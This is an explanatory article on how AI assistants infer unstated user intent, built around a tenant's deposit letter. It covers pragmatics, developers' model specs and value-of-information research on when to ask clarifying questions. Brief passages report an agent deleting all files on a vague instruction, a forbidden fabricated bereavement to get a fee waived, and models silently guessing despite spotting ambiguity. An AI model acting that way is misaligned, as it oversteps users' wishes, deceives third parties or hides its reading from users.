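# Spelling out what users mean: clarifying questions, restatement and stated assumptions in AI assistants, and when they distort

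## What a request leaves unsaid

People who ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude for something put only part of what they want into words. The rest, including their purpose, preferences, standards and limits, is their implicit intent. People also leave things unsaid when they make requests of each other, and philosophers and linguists worked out most of the vocabulary for this decades before such assistants existed. Developers took it up later as a practical problem, and they now publish documents on how their models should treat what users leave out.

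One example will serve throughout. A tenant has moved out of a flat and the landlord has kept her deposit. She drafts a long message to him, pastes it into an assistant and adds "make this shorter". The draft covers the date she left, the state of the flat and the sum he owes her, and near the end she writes, "I'd rather not have to take this any further." She leaves things unsaid to both the assistant and the landlord, and the assistant has to deal with both sets of omissions when it shortens the draft.

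### Kinds of unsaid content

Some unsaid content only completes the meaning of the words. In the request, "this" refers to the pasted draft, and "shorter" means shorter than the draft is now. In the letter, "this" refers to the quarrel over the deposit, and taking it further means something like a formal complaint or a court claim. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who set out relevance theory in *Relevance* (1986), call the result an explicature, which is the sentence plus whatever a hearer must fill in from context to make it a complete statement. The letter's explicature is roughly "I would prefer not to have to start formal proceedings over my deposit." One test is to imagine the landlord answering "that's not true". He would be disputing the completed statement, perhaps because he thinks the tenant would enjoy a court case, and not anything she only hinted at.

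What she hinted at is that she will start proceedings if the money does not come. The philosopher Paul Grice, in lectures of 1967 that appeared in print as *Logic and Conversation* (1975), called this an implicature: something a speaker conveys without saying it, and can still deny having said. Grice thought that hearers could reason their way to an implicature if they assumed that the speaker was cooperating, which for him meant giving enough information, saying only what she has grounds to believe, keeping to the point and being clear. The landlord's reasoning might run like this:

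1. She has told me about a preference of hers, which on its own is no use to me in a letter about money.
2. She presumably means it to bear on the deposit.
3. It does bear on the deposit if she is ready to go further and the decision depends on what I do.
4. She knows that I can work this out, and she has done nothing to stop me.
5. So she is letting me know that she will go further unless I pay.

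Grice's test for implied content is whether the speaker can take it back without contradicting herself. A tenant who writes to her landlord "I'd rather not have to take this any further" hints at a threat. She could add "and I won't, whatever you decide", which would be strange but consistent. She couldn't add "and I'd love to", because that contradicts what she actually wrote. If she later insists that she never threatened anyone, she may be right about her words and still convince nobody. People often hint so that they can deny it later, and an assistant that rewrites the line as a plain threat takes away that option.

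The test does not settle every case. Robyn Carston, who did much to develop the notion of explicature, holds that speakers can also cancel the parts that hearers fill in. The tenant, for example, could add that by "this" she meant only the argument about the cleaning bill. Noel Burton-Roberts disagrees, arguing that such a speaker is clarifying what she said rather than cancelling it. It is safer to run both tests and count content as an implicature only if the speaker can withdraw it and a reply of "that's not true" would not deny it.

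A presupposition is something a speaker treats as already settled. By writing "any further", the tenant assumes that the matter is already under way. The standard test is to turn the sentence into a denial or a question and see whether the assumption remains. "I won't take this any further" and "Will you take this any further?" both still presuppose that the matter is under way. A landlord who disagrees has to interrupt the conversation to say so ("hang on, further than what?"). Requests have presuppositions too. If the tenant writes "cut the second apology" and her draft has only one, the assistant cannot follow the request as worded and has to point this out or guess what she meant. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it intends its models to behave, on August 18, 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or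 unsupported premises.

The purpose behind a request differs from all of these because the user may not be trying to communicate it. The tenant wants her money back. She may also want to sound calmer, or to fit the message into a letting agent's contact form, and each of these aims would call for a different short version. Users can deny having a purpose and still have it, so denial isn't a useful test here. Asking what would make the request pointless can help. If the landlord pays this afternoon and she no longer needs a shorter letter, she was after the money. She had another purpose as well if she still wants the letter, perhaps as a template for a friend with the same landlord.

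Users also have standards too obvious to mention. The tenant expects the short version to be in English, to give the right sum and to contain no invented court date. She would not have listed these standards, but she would object at once if the assistant broke one, which is a good test for them. No user could list them all. John Searle's essay *Literal Meaning* (1978) makes this point with a man who orders a hamburger and receives it inside a block of solid plastic. The man never ruled that out, and no waiter would think he had to. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a similar case from the newest Model Spec, of October 29, 2026. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline turns out to make exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed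 and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

These kinds sometimes overlap. Most people who write "make this shorter" want the message to keep its meaning. That could be an implicature, since the user can add "and change whatever you like" without contradiction, or a standard too obvious to mention. The label matters less than whether the user tried to convey what she wanted. She can complain that the assistant misunderstood her only if she did; otherwise, her complaint is that it failed to think of something.

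### Common ground and grounding

How much a speaker can leave out depends on what she and her hearer share. Philosophers and linguists, most notably Robert Stalnaker, call this common ground, meaning what both parties take each other to know and accept in a conversation. Both knowing a fact is not enough. If the landlord lost a deposit case last year and the tenant has heard about it, she can safely hint at it only if she thinks he will realise that she knows.

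Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991) describes how people add to their common ground as they talk. People use questions, acknowledgements and restatements to establish that the other person has understood, a process called grounding. On this account, what a speaker says joins the common ground only once the hearer gives some evidence of understanding. A nod or a fitting reply is often enough. People look for as much evidence as their purpose requires, so someone taking down a phone number repeats the digits.

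Clark and Brennan also compared media. People talking face to face can see and hear each other and interrupt at any moment. People writing to each other lose those advantages but can reread and revise. Chat with an assistant is closer to writing. A friend reading the tenant's draft across the table would raise an eyebrow at the last line, and the tenant would explain. With an assistant, her first evidence of how it understood her may be the finished letter. She has to compare the letter with her draft to find out what the assistant took her to mean, and she may not notice if the last line is missing.

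User and assistant also have trouble telling what information they share. OpenAI (2025) explained in the October 2025 Model Spec that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations down before the model processes them, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Users may also be unaware of instructions that an app's developer has placed ahead of their own. Memory across conversations can cause the reverse problem, since the model may use something the user has forgotten telling it. Such a detail is not yet common ground by the definition above.

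OpenAI has added a subsection on this, "consider context carefully", to the newest edition of its Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. In one example from Clubic, a user asks for a marketing plan, and ChatGPT should use the names of the three restaurants from earlier conversations without asking which company the user means. In another, a user who has confided a pregnancy to ChatGPT wants a message to colleagues about changing the restaurant. The message should mention only dietary restrictions, because the colleagues do not know about the pregnancy. Similarly, in the deposit letter, what the tenant and the assistant both know differs from what the tenant and the landlord both know.

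### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An ambiguous request can be read in two or more distinct ways. Suppose the tenant writes "cut the second paragraph and the last line if it sounds rude". The condition may apply only to the last line or to both cuts. An underspecified request leaves out information needed for the right response. The words "make this shorter" have one reading, but they don't give a length, so half a page and two lines would both comply.

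*Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (Zwicky and Sadock, 1975) discusses a test that linguists use to tell ambiguity from vagueness, which adds a second clause that depends on the first. "Make this shorter, and do the same with my email to the agency" is vague, so the assistant can halve one text and trim a single line from the other without seeming odd. When an instruction is ambiguous between cutting a paragraph and cutting it only if it is rude, "do the same" applies one reading to both texts. An assistant that cut the paragraph unconditionally in the letter and only if rude in the email would seem to be playing with the words.

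An ambiguous request has a short list of possible readings, so an assistant can ask the user to pick one. When information is missing, there is often no such list, and the assistant has to ask an open question or settle on a default. An assistant also can't tell from the words alone whether a request is missing information that matters. The tenant's "make this shorter" is complete if she will be content with any version under a page, but if she has to paste the result into a form that takes 500 characters, it leaves out the limit that determines whether she can use the result.

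### Four ways to respond

Faced with a gap in a request, an assistant has four responses open to it:

- It can act in silence, returning a shorter letter and nothing else. It has still adopted a reading, and the user can find out which one only from the result.
- It can restate the request, giving its own wording of what it takes the user to want: "You'd like a shorter message that still warns him you may go further." It may then wait for a yes or carry on. If it writes only "you'd like this shorter", that is an echo, a restatement that repeats the request without adding an interpretation, and the tenant learns nothing about how the assistant read her.
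- It can state an assumption, which means adopting a reading, doing the work and disclosing the reading along with it: "I kept the last sentence because I took it as a deliberate warning."
- It can ask a clarifying question, before or during the work: "Do you want to keep the last sentence?"

An assistant that guesses what the user meant without saying so leaves all the checking to her, while one that asks makes her do some work before she gets the result. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and how disruptive a question would be.

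The examples in OpenAI's newest Model Spec cover much of this range. According to Clubic, if a user who has told ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse wants cupcakes for their child's class, ChatGPT should order them without comment. If the same user wants a chocolate fondant, it should ask once and place the order if they confirm. The same instruction leads to different responses only because of its purpose, which the user left partly unsaid. Before booking a business trip to London, ChatGPT should present the user with precise terms, including a budget of at most $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the job. This is close to a restatement, but it also defines what ChatGPT may do. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example of a stated assumption, in which a user comparing job offers has mentioned before that predictable hours matter. The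 model may rely on that if it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

Assistants can also combine the four. For example, a model can ask a question and keep working on whatever does not depend on the answer. OpenAI's developer guide for GPT-6.2, a model family released on November 17, 2026, points to a tool for this, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. The developer has to build that tool into the app.

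### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Both companies warn that the models fall short of these documents, which are therefore evidence of what the companies want rather than of how the models act.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* divides what a user wants into several parts. Immediate desires are the specific outcomes the user wants from this exchange, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word can be too literal an answer. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want new content. Final goals are the motives behind the request. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices without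 necessarily fixing them. Background desiderata are standards a response should meet, such as staying in the same programming language, that the user might not mention even when spelling out their goals.

This gives fairly definite advice about the deposit letter. A model reads the tenant too literally if it removes only one adjective, and too liberally if it rebuilds her argument. If the draft gives two different figures for the deposit, Claude should mention it. The parts also match the kinds of unsaid content reasonably well: final goals correspond to the purpose, background desiderata to the obvious standards, and immediate desires to both explicature and implicature.

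Anthropic also wants Claude to interpret instructions charitably when they come from operators, the businesses that build products on Claude. An airline might tell Claude not to discuss current weather conditions. A new employee given that instruction would assume that the airline does not want to seem to be giving authoritative advice on delays, and Anthropic wants Claude to assume the same. But it does not want Claude to assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and says that Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It leaves Claude to judge which ambiguities are genuine, which fits its stated preference for cultivating judgement over laying down rules.

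OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. By February 2025, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the corresponding section was titled "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". It was a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the Spec, which users can override through context alone. OpenAI's example is a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate and so lifts the guideline against swearing. A model therefore has to infer a user's unspoken wishes even to decide whether to ask about them.

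OpenAI is stricter with agents, which are models that take actions such as sending email or deleting files. In its standard example of a misunderstood task, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent. According to OpenAI's release notes, the Spec has also required since September 2025 that agents act only with the user's "explicit or implicit agreement" on permitted actions, subgoals and costs.

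The October 29, 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". According to Clubic, OpenAI also considers it paternalistic for a model to secretly decide what the user wants deep down, and tells its models never to confuse a prediction of the user's choice with a decision the user has made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new document philosophically and practically similar to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The cupcake example seems open to that complaint, since hardly anyone would stop to ask.

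The two companies agree that an assistant should read for intent without overdoing it. They differ most on stating assumptions. OpenAI includes this practice in a section title and in the job-offer example, and it reappears in the suggested prompts for GPT-6.2. According to Search Engine Journal, these prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop to ask only when the scope changes significantly, when it is blocked or when the user has to make a decision, and it should check before any irreversible step. For real ambiguity, Anthropic's passage on reading requests suggests only asking the user. It describes users' unspoken wants in more detail than OpenAI's published rules of 2025 do, but gives less guidance on what to do with a reading that is probably right.

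The tenant's last sentence is one such case. It adds no facts, so a model trying to shorten the text could easily take it for padding. GPT-6.2, following OpenAI's advice, would probably either keep or cut the sentence and tell the tenant which it did, because she can still change the text before sending it. Claude's response under Anthropic's wording depends largely on whether it detects an ambiguity there.

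## Choosing between acting, stating an assumption and asking

When an assistant notices two readings of a request, it has to decide what to do about them. Decision theorists developed a method for such choices in the 1960s, and several research groups have recently applied it to language models. The assistant lists what the user might mean and estimates how likely each meaning is. It then estimates how good the result would be if it acted now, and how good it would probably be if the user answered a question first. Asking is worthwhile when the improvement outweighs the trouble to the user.

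The tenant's request to "make this shorter" is simple enough to work through with numbers. Suppose she wants either the wording trimmed, with her account of the flat and the dates left in, or everything cut except the demand for her money.

### Weighing the possible intents

The assistant begins with a probability for each intent, say 0.7 for trimmed wording and 0.3 for only the demand. Whenever the tenant adds something, it revises these by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each intent by the chance that a user with that intent would have sent this message, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With b for the assistant's belief, θ for the user's intent and ∝ for "proportional to", the rule is:

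new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(message | θ)

Suppose the tenant adds "he never reads long emails". Perhaps half of the users who want only the demand would add this, and a fifth of those who want trimmed wording. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which rescale to about 0.52 and 0.48. Trimmed wording was a fairly confident guess before the remark, but now the two readings are about equally likely.

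*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds on this rule in REVOIR, a method for language models to decide whether to ask or act. To apply the rule, the assistant needs a model of the user to estimate what people with each intent would write. If that model is poor, the revised probabilities will be poor too.

### What a question is worth

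We can score the right draft 10 and the wrong one 4, because the tenant can still make some use of the wrong one. At the original probabilities, returning the trimmed letter has an average score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and returning the bare demand has an average of 5.8. An assistant that has to act without asking will therefore trim the wording. If it asks first and the tenant answers clearly, it can deliver the right draft every time and score 10. The difference of 1.8 is the value of information, the expected improvement in the result from learning something before acting. Asking is worthwhile if the tenant's time and irritation amount to less than 1.8 on the same scale.

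Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the rule this way:

VoI(q) = V(after the answer to q) − V(now)

Here V is the expected result of the best action available, and the assistant averages V(after the answer) over the answers the user might give. It then subtracts a penalty for the effort each candidate question demands and asks the question with the highest remaining value, if that value is positive. The decision therefore depends on how unsure the assistant is, how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort the question demands. After the tenant's remark about long emails, the best available action is to send back the bare demand, with an expected result of 7.1. Learning more about her has raised the value of asking the same question to 2.9.

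If we ignore the time and effort of asking, more information can't make an ideal assistant's expected result worse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include a proof of this well-known result, which holds because the assistant can still do whatever it would have done without the answer. It gains when some answer would change what it does. An assistant that would trim the wording whatever the tenant said gains nothing by asking her. The proof also assumes that a question changes only what the assistant knows, but people may check a result less carefully once they have answered questions about it.

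Answers can also be unreliable. The tenant may not have decided what she wants, or may misunderstand the question. If her answer matches what she really wants nine times in ten, the question is worth 1.2 instead of 1.8. At seven times in ten it is worth nothing, because even an answer of "only the demand" gives the assistant no reason to prefer either draft, so it can trim the wording whatever she says.

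### Corrections, stated assumptions and irreversible actions

So far the tenant has had to use whatever she gets. In a chat she can usually read the draft and object, which makes acting less risky. REVOIR takes this into account by giving acting a value of its own:

V(act) = R(act now) + E[R(act again after a correction) − C(correction)]

V(ask) = E[V(act after the answer) − C(question) − C(answer)]

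R is the expected reward of an action minus its cost, C is a cost to the user and E is an average over what the user might want and say. The assistant asks only if V(ask) is greater than V(act). Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the whole expected reward after an answer. Dong and colleagues subtract the reward of acting now from that value, whereas Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for it only when comparing V(ask) with V(act).

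If the tenant notices every error and correcting one reduces the draft's value to her by 2, a wrong draft ends up worth 8. The table shows this calculation and some other cases, each of which assumes that a question would get a clear answer.

| What happens after the assistant acts | Expected result of acting | A question pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant uses whatever she gets | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 | 1.8 |
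| She notices every error and corrects it at a cost of 2 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 | 0.6 |
| She notices half the errors | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4) = 8.8 | 1.2 |
| The assistant states its assumption, and she notices 90% of errors | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4) = 9.28, minus the cost of reading the statement | 0.72 plus that reading cost |
| The assistant sends the email itself, and a wrong one is worth −20 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1 | 9 |

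A stated assumption helps by making errors easier to notice. Suppose the tenant would otherwise miss half of them, but would notice 90% after reading a line such as "I trimmed the wording and kept your account of the flat". The line then raises the expected result from 8.8 to 9.28. It is worth including if the effort of reading it subtracts less than 0.48, which is probably true of a short sentence. If reading it subtracts 0.1 and answering a question subtracts 1, acting silently scores 8.8, asking scores 9.0 and stating the assumption scores 9.18. A designer who compared only acting silently with asking would choose to ask and miss the better option. The 90% figure is invented, however, and the case for stating assumptions depends on how often people really notice the errors.

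If the assistant sends the email itself, the tenant can't correct a wrong letter before it reaches the landlord, so even an annoying question is worth asking. This result matches OpenAI's advice that GPT-6.2 should state reversible assumptions and carry on, but check before any irreversible step. The probabilities are the same in every row of the table, so the calculation favours asking here because the mistake can't be undone, not because the request is more ambiguous.

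### Information gain as a different target

Many methods for choosing questions aim only to reduce the assistant's uncertainty, regardless of whether that improves the result. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the assistant is sure of one possibility and highest when all of them are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after the answer. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) explains that in a guessing game such as twenty questions, the most informative yes/no question rules out half of the remaining candidates. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (2024) uses expected information gain as the reward when a language model picks its next question. Aiming only to reduce uncertainty makes sense when the whole task is to identify something.

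The tenant's assistant has a different task. Finding out what she means by "shorter" would remove 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the assistant also can't tell whether she will post the letter or email it, and thinks each equally likely. Asking that would remove a full bit, so an assistant that maximised information gain would ask it first. But the draft would be the same either way, so the answer wouldn't help her.

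Information gain also doesn't account for stakes. The question about "shorter" removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty whether the assistant returns a draft or sends the email, but its value is 1.8 in the first case and 9 in the second. When the tenant's answers are right only seven times in ten, her answer still removes about 0.1 bits, even though it could not improve the draft she gets.

A confidence threshold has a similar flaw. An assistant that asks whenever it is less than 80% sure would send the email without asking at 85%, even though a question would be worth up to 4.5. Dong and colleagues object that developers have to tune such thresholds by hand for every task and every level of cost. Their own method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping.

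Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that their formula reduces to information gain when asking carries no penalty, acting leads to no corrections, and the reward for a good result is replaced with the logarithm of the probability the assistant assigns to the user's intent. Information gain is therefore the right target for an assistant whose only aim is to be sure what the user means.

Information gain has the practical advantage that nobody has to say how good each possible result would be. It can also take account of whether a person is able to answer. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a robot learns what someone wants by showing them alternative movements and asking which they prefer. An older selection method could choose identical movements, since the robot can't predict which one the person will pick. Information gain rules this out because the person's choice would reveal nothing about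 their preferences.

Researchers still build new systems that use uncertainty to decide when to ask. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) have several language models answer the same query, group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. If the entropy is above a fixed threshold of 0.45, the query counts as needing clarification. They concede that some queries with high entropy "remain answerable under reasonable assumptions", while others get consistent answers despite lacking essential information. So they have another model judge the query itself, and a further one settle any disagreement. With the deposit letter, a dozen models might produce a dozen differently worded drafts that would all satisfy the tenant. They might also all cut her last sentence, and the entropy would not show that this mattered.

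### REVOIR in practice

No assistant can list everything a user might want, so REVOIR considers only a few possible intents. In its question-answering version, a language model proposes five hypotheses about the user's intent and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales these scores and uses them as probabilities. The model also proposes five questions. For each question, it answers as a user with each intent in turn, updates the probabilities, drafts the reply it would then give and scores that reply. REVOIR then compares the best question with acting immediately.

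Users say how many words they are willing to read and write per message, and the burden on them counts as zero within that budget. Beyond it, the burden rises steadily with the number of words and reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the budget.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call myopic. Such a method may rate "Is there a length limit?" as almost worthless, because a yes would help the assistant only after a follow-up question about how long the letter can be.

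Their household test used a benchmark called ADAPT, in which an assistant prepares breakfast in a text simulation for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of those preferences that the result satisfies. All the figures below are for versions of the assistant built on the language model Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Preferences satisfied, familiar / new users | Questions asked |
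|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% / 28.6% | 0 |
| Reflection-DPO, fine-tuned for the task | 44.1% / 42.9% | 9.8 / 9.5 |
| Always asks | 52.1% / 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% / 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8% / 56.0% | about 2 |
| Assistant told the preferences | 65.5% / 65.5% | 0 |

Without any training, REVOIR beat the fine-tuned model by 13 to 15 points while asking about a fifth as many questions. But the examples in its prompt were the familiar users' true preference profiles, so the prompt already contained the right profile for each of them. The 56% for new users is the fairer figure. Without examples, REVOIR only matched the assistant that always asked, though with two questions instead of 22.

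The gains also depended on how REVOIR represented uncertainty about the user's preferences. The versions in the table tracked each preference separately. Other versions weighed whole sets of preferences against each other, and without examples they satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as ordinary prompting. So an assistant that compares the value of asking with that of acting also needs a reasonable representation of what is still uncertain.

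Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has a different answer for each version of the film, and the margins were smaller. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR's elaborate calculation added very little accuracy over ReAct, a standard prompting method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. REVOIR scored 0.544 out of 1 with about four questions, while ReAct scored 0.541 with slightly fewer questions and less than a sixth of the text processing. Answering directly scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the right answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619.

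REVOIR stood out more when the user could correct a wrong answer. At its largest word budget, allowing corrections reduced its questions from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation, with 1.3 corrections. A version that maximised information gain only dropped from 9.1 questions to 8.5, and it needed corrections as well. An assistant that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold went from about four questions to ten, because the threshold didn't account for the possibility that being corrected might take less effort than asking.

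Ordinary reasoning models did not make up the difference by thinking longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, at five levels of reasoning effort. The model asked less as effort rose, and very little above the low setting, while its accuracy improved only slightly and unevenly. They suggest that such models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to the question as they have interpreted it.

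When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, did more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers unexpectedly beat every method that asked questions, because they covered several readings at once. Asked about Santa, it listed the actors in film and television versions from 1947 to 1994. The scoring didn't penalize length, which favored long answers. Still, the tenant's assistant could also cover both readings by returning both drafts. That is worth 10 minus the effort of reading the extra draft, and the bare demand is only a line or two long. This stops working when there are many readings or when the assistant has to send one email.

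### Recognising ambiguity without asking

A model that spots an ambiguity won't necessarily ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" could refer to the film of 1982, 1999 or 2014. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, nine of the ten models flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, none of the ten asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o flagged 80% but asked for clarification on about 0.5%.

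Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them ask clarifying questions even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had asked most often, did so on 4.9% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 2.4% with them. Su and Cardie think the models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable, even though background material can't show which film the user means. They attribute the pattern to training that rewards answers that look helpful.

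"Knowing" may be too strong a word, because the models also flagged many clear questions as ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones, so it distinguished the two groups only modestly. If it had asked for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity, it would have bothered users needlessly on most of the clear questions. The prompts also told the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged them from asking.

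The bigger problem here is that the study has no category for stated assumptions. It would count "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn played Annie" as a plain answer, just like the name alone, although only the full sentence lets a user who meant the 2014 film notice the misunderstanding. Some of the answers that Su and Cardie count as hiding an ambiguity may therefore have stated which reading they assumed. A silent guess is also not always a mistake, since most people lose only a few seconds if they get the wrong actor. All ten models are old, but the behaviour of GPT-5.4-mini at higher reasoning effort suggests that the tendency not to ask has not gone away.

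### Limiting the number of questions

Some assistants instead ask too many questions. A developer can cap the number of questions per task, and *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested such interruption budgets on eight models. The tasks covered online shopping and customer service for shops, airlines and telecoms. Simulated users began with a vague goal and revealed details only when asked. Without a cap, the models asked 2.84 questions per session on average.

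Zhang and colleagues also wanted to count the burden of each question, since asking someone to confirm their only order wastes their time in a way that asking for their size does not. They therefore charge:

cost of a session = sum over its questions of (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

A language model scores reading effort and avoidability, each from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if the user has already answered it, the assistant could look up the answer, the task doesn't need the answer, or the user couldn't supply it. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher overall score more tiring in 75% of judgments. Most of that agreement came from the avoidability score, so avoidable questions seem to bother people more than long ones.

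| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Loss in task score (out of 100) | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The budgets preserved 86% to 94% of the total score, but this overstates their success, because assistants that asked nothing already earned much of that total. Assistants limited to a single question lost half of the gain from asking. According to Zhang and colleagues, the questions beyond the third earned about 1.8 points per unit of user attention. A user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit is better off with the cap.

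A cap on questions is crude. An assistant that valued every question correctly would never ask one whose burden outweighed its benefit, so a cap could only prevent good questions. Caps sometimes help, which suggests that current models misjudge the value of their questions. Telling them to ask sparingly reduced the burden of their questions by only 16%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter adapted from the method of Dong and colleagues, but it did not reduce the demand on users' attention at all. In a follow-up on three GPT models under the same cap, assistants with the filter chose worse questions and scored 4.6 points lower for the same demand on attention. The filter compares the estimated information gain about the user's needs with a threshold. It leaves out how much the answer would improve the result, which REVOIR adds. The experiment is therefore better evidence against information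 gain than against the full value-of-information calculation.

Models differed greatly in how well they asked questions. Without a cap, GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.6 gained more than seven points per unit of attention, and no other model gained more than 3.3. The number of questions a model asked was not a reliable measure of how well it asked. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

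Having the model review each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on users' attention by another 13%, with little loss in score. When that demand was held equal, reviewing without the record led to worse results than not reviewing at all. Even with the record, the reviewing model in online shopping sometimes mistook an option listed on a product page for something the user had asked for. Asking too few good questions was also a bigger problem there than asking too many bad ones. Even without a cap, the assistants learned only 31% of the requirements that the simulated shoppers were holding back.

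### Simulated users, invented costs and missing intents

Almost all of these results come from users simulated by language models. REVOIR's simulated user has a precise written intent, uses it to answer questions in one sentence, and checks every reply against it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a less cooperative version, which answered 20% of clarification requests with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", and most of REVOIR's advantage remained.

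They also had people read finished conversations while playing the user, and the readers agreed with the simulated user about whether the final answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. Of 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, the readers accepted ten, and six of those ten conflicted with the intent the readers had been given. The readers either missed the conflict or didn't mind it. Six cases prove little, but they suggest that real users would send fewer corrections than simulated ones do, which would make acting without asking or stating an assumption riskier than the simulation implies. In the tenant's case, this would move the figure from 9.4 back towards 8.8 or 8.2.

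How simulated users behave can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra with a single reviewed question scored 11.7 points higher when simulated users disclosed only what the assistant asked about, but 2.5 points lower when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. They say nobody knows which kind of user is more realistic, and advise testing with both.

The values assigned to outcomes and the penalties for asking are also mostly guesses. Dong and colleagues set a correct medical diagnosis at ten times the value of a correct guess in an animal game. In the breakfast test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set a penalty of 0.0005 per question on a scale where a perfect meal earned 1, so asking carried almost no penalty. These choices affect when the assistant should ask. If the tenant's wrong draft is worth 8 instead of 4, the largest penalty that still justifies a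 question falls from 1.8 to 0.6, and she could hardly say herself which figure is right. Zhang and colleagues report the break-even point, which avoids assuming a value for the user's attention, but the assistant still has to decide which side of that point a particular user is on.

The hardest problem to fix is an intent the assistant never considered, because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tenant wants neither draft, because she has to fit the message into a form with a 500-character limit, and that either draft would then be worth 4 to her. The assistant has considered only two intents, so it still values a question at 1.8. Asking "trimmed wording, or only the demand?" is actually worth 1.44, since it gives her no way to mention the form. Asking "what do you need it for?" is worth up to 2.64, though it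 takes more effort to answer. Dong and colleagues restrict their assistant to yes/no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable, which rules out the better question here.

REVOIR is less rigid because the model can propose new hypotheses after each message, so it can pick up an intent that the user has just revealed. But the model must first ask about that intent or be corrected. If an assistant takes the last sentence of the tenant's letter for padding, it has no hypothesis in which she means it as a warning, so it calculates that asking about the sentence has no value.

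## How models learn to ask useful clarifying questions

Methods such as REVOIR choose from a list of questions that a language model has proposed, so they can do no better than the best question on the list. Researchers have tried several ways of training models to ask better questions. These differ mainly in how they decide whether a question was good.

### What makes a question useful

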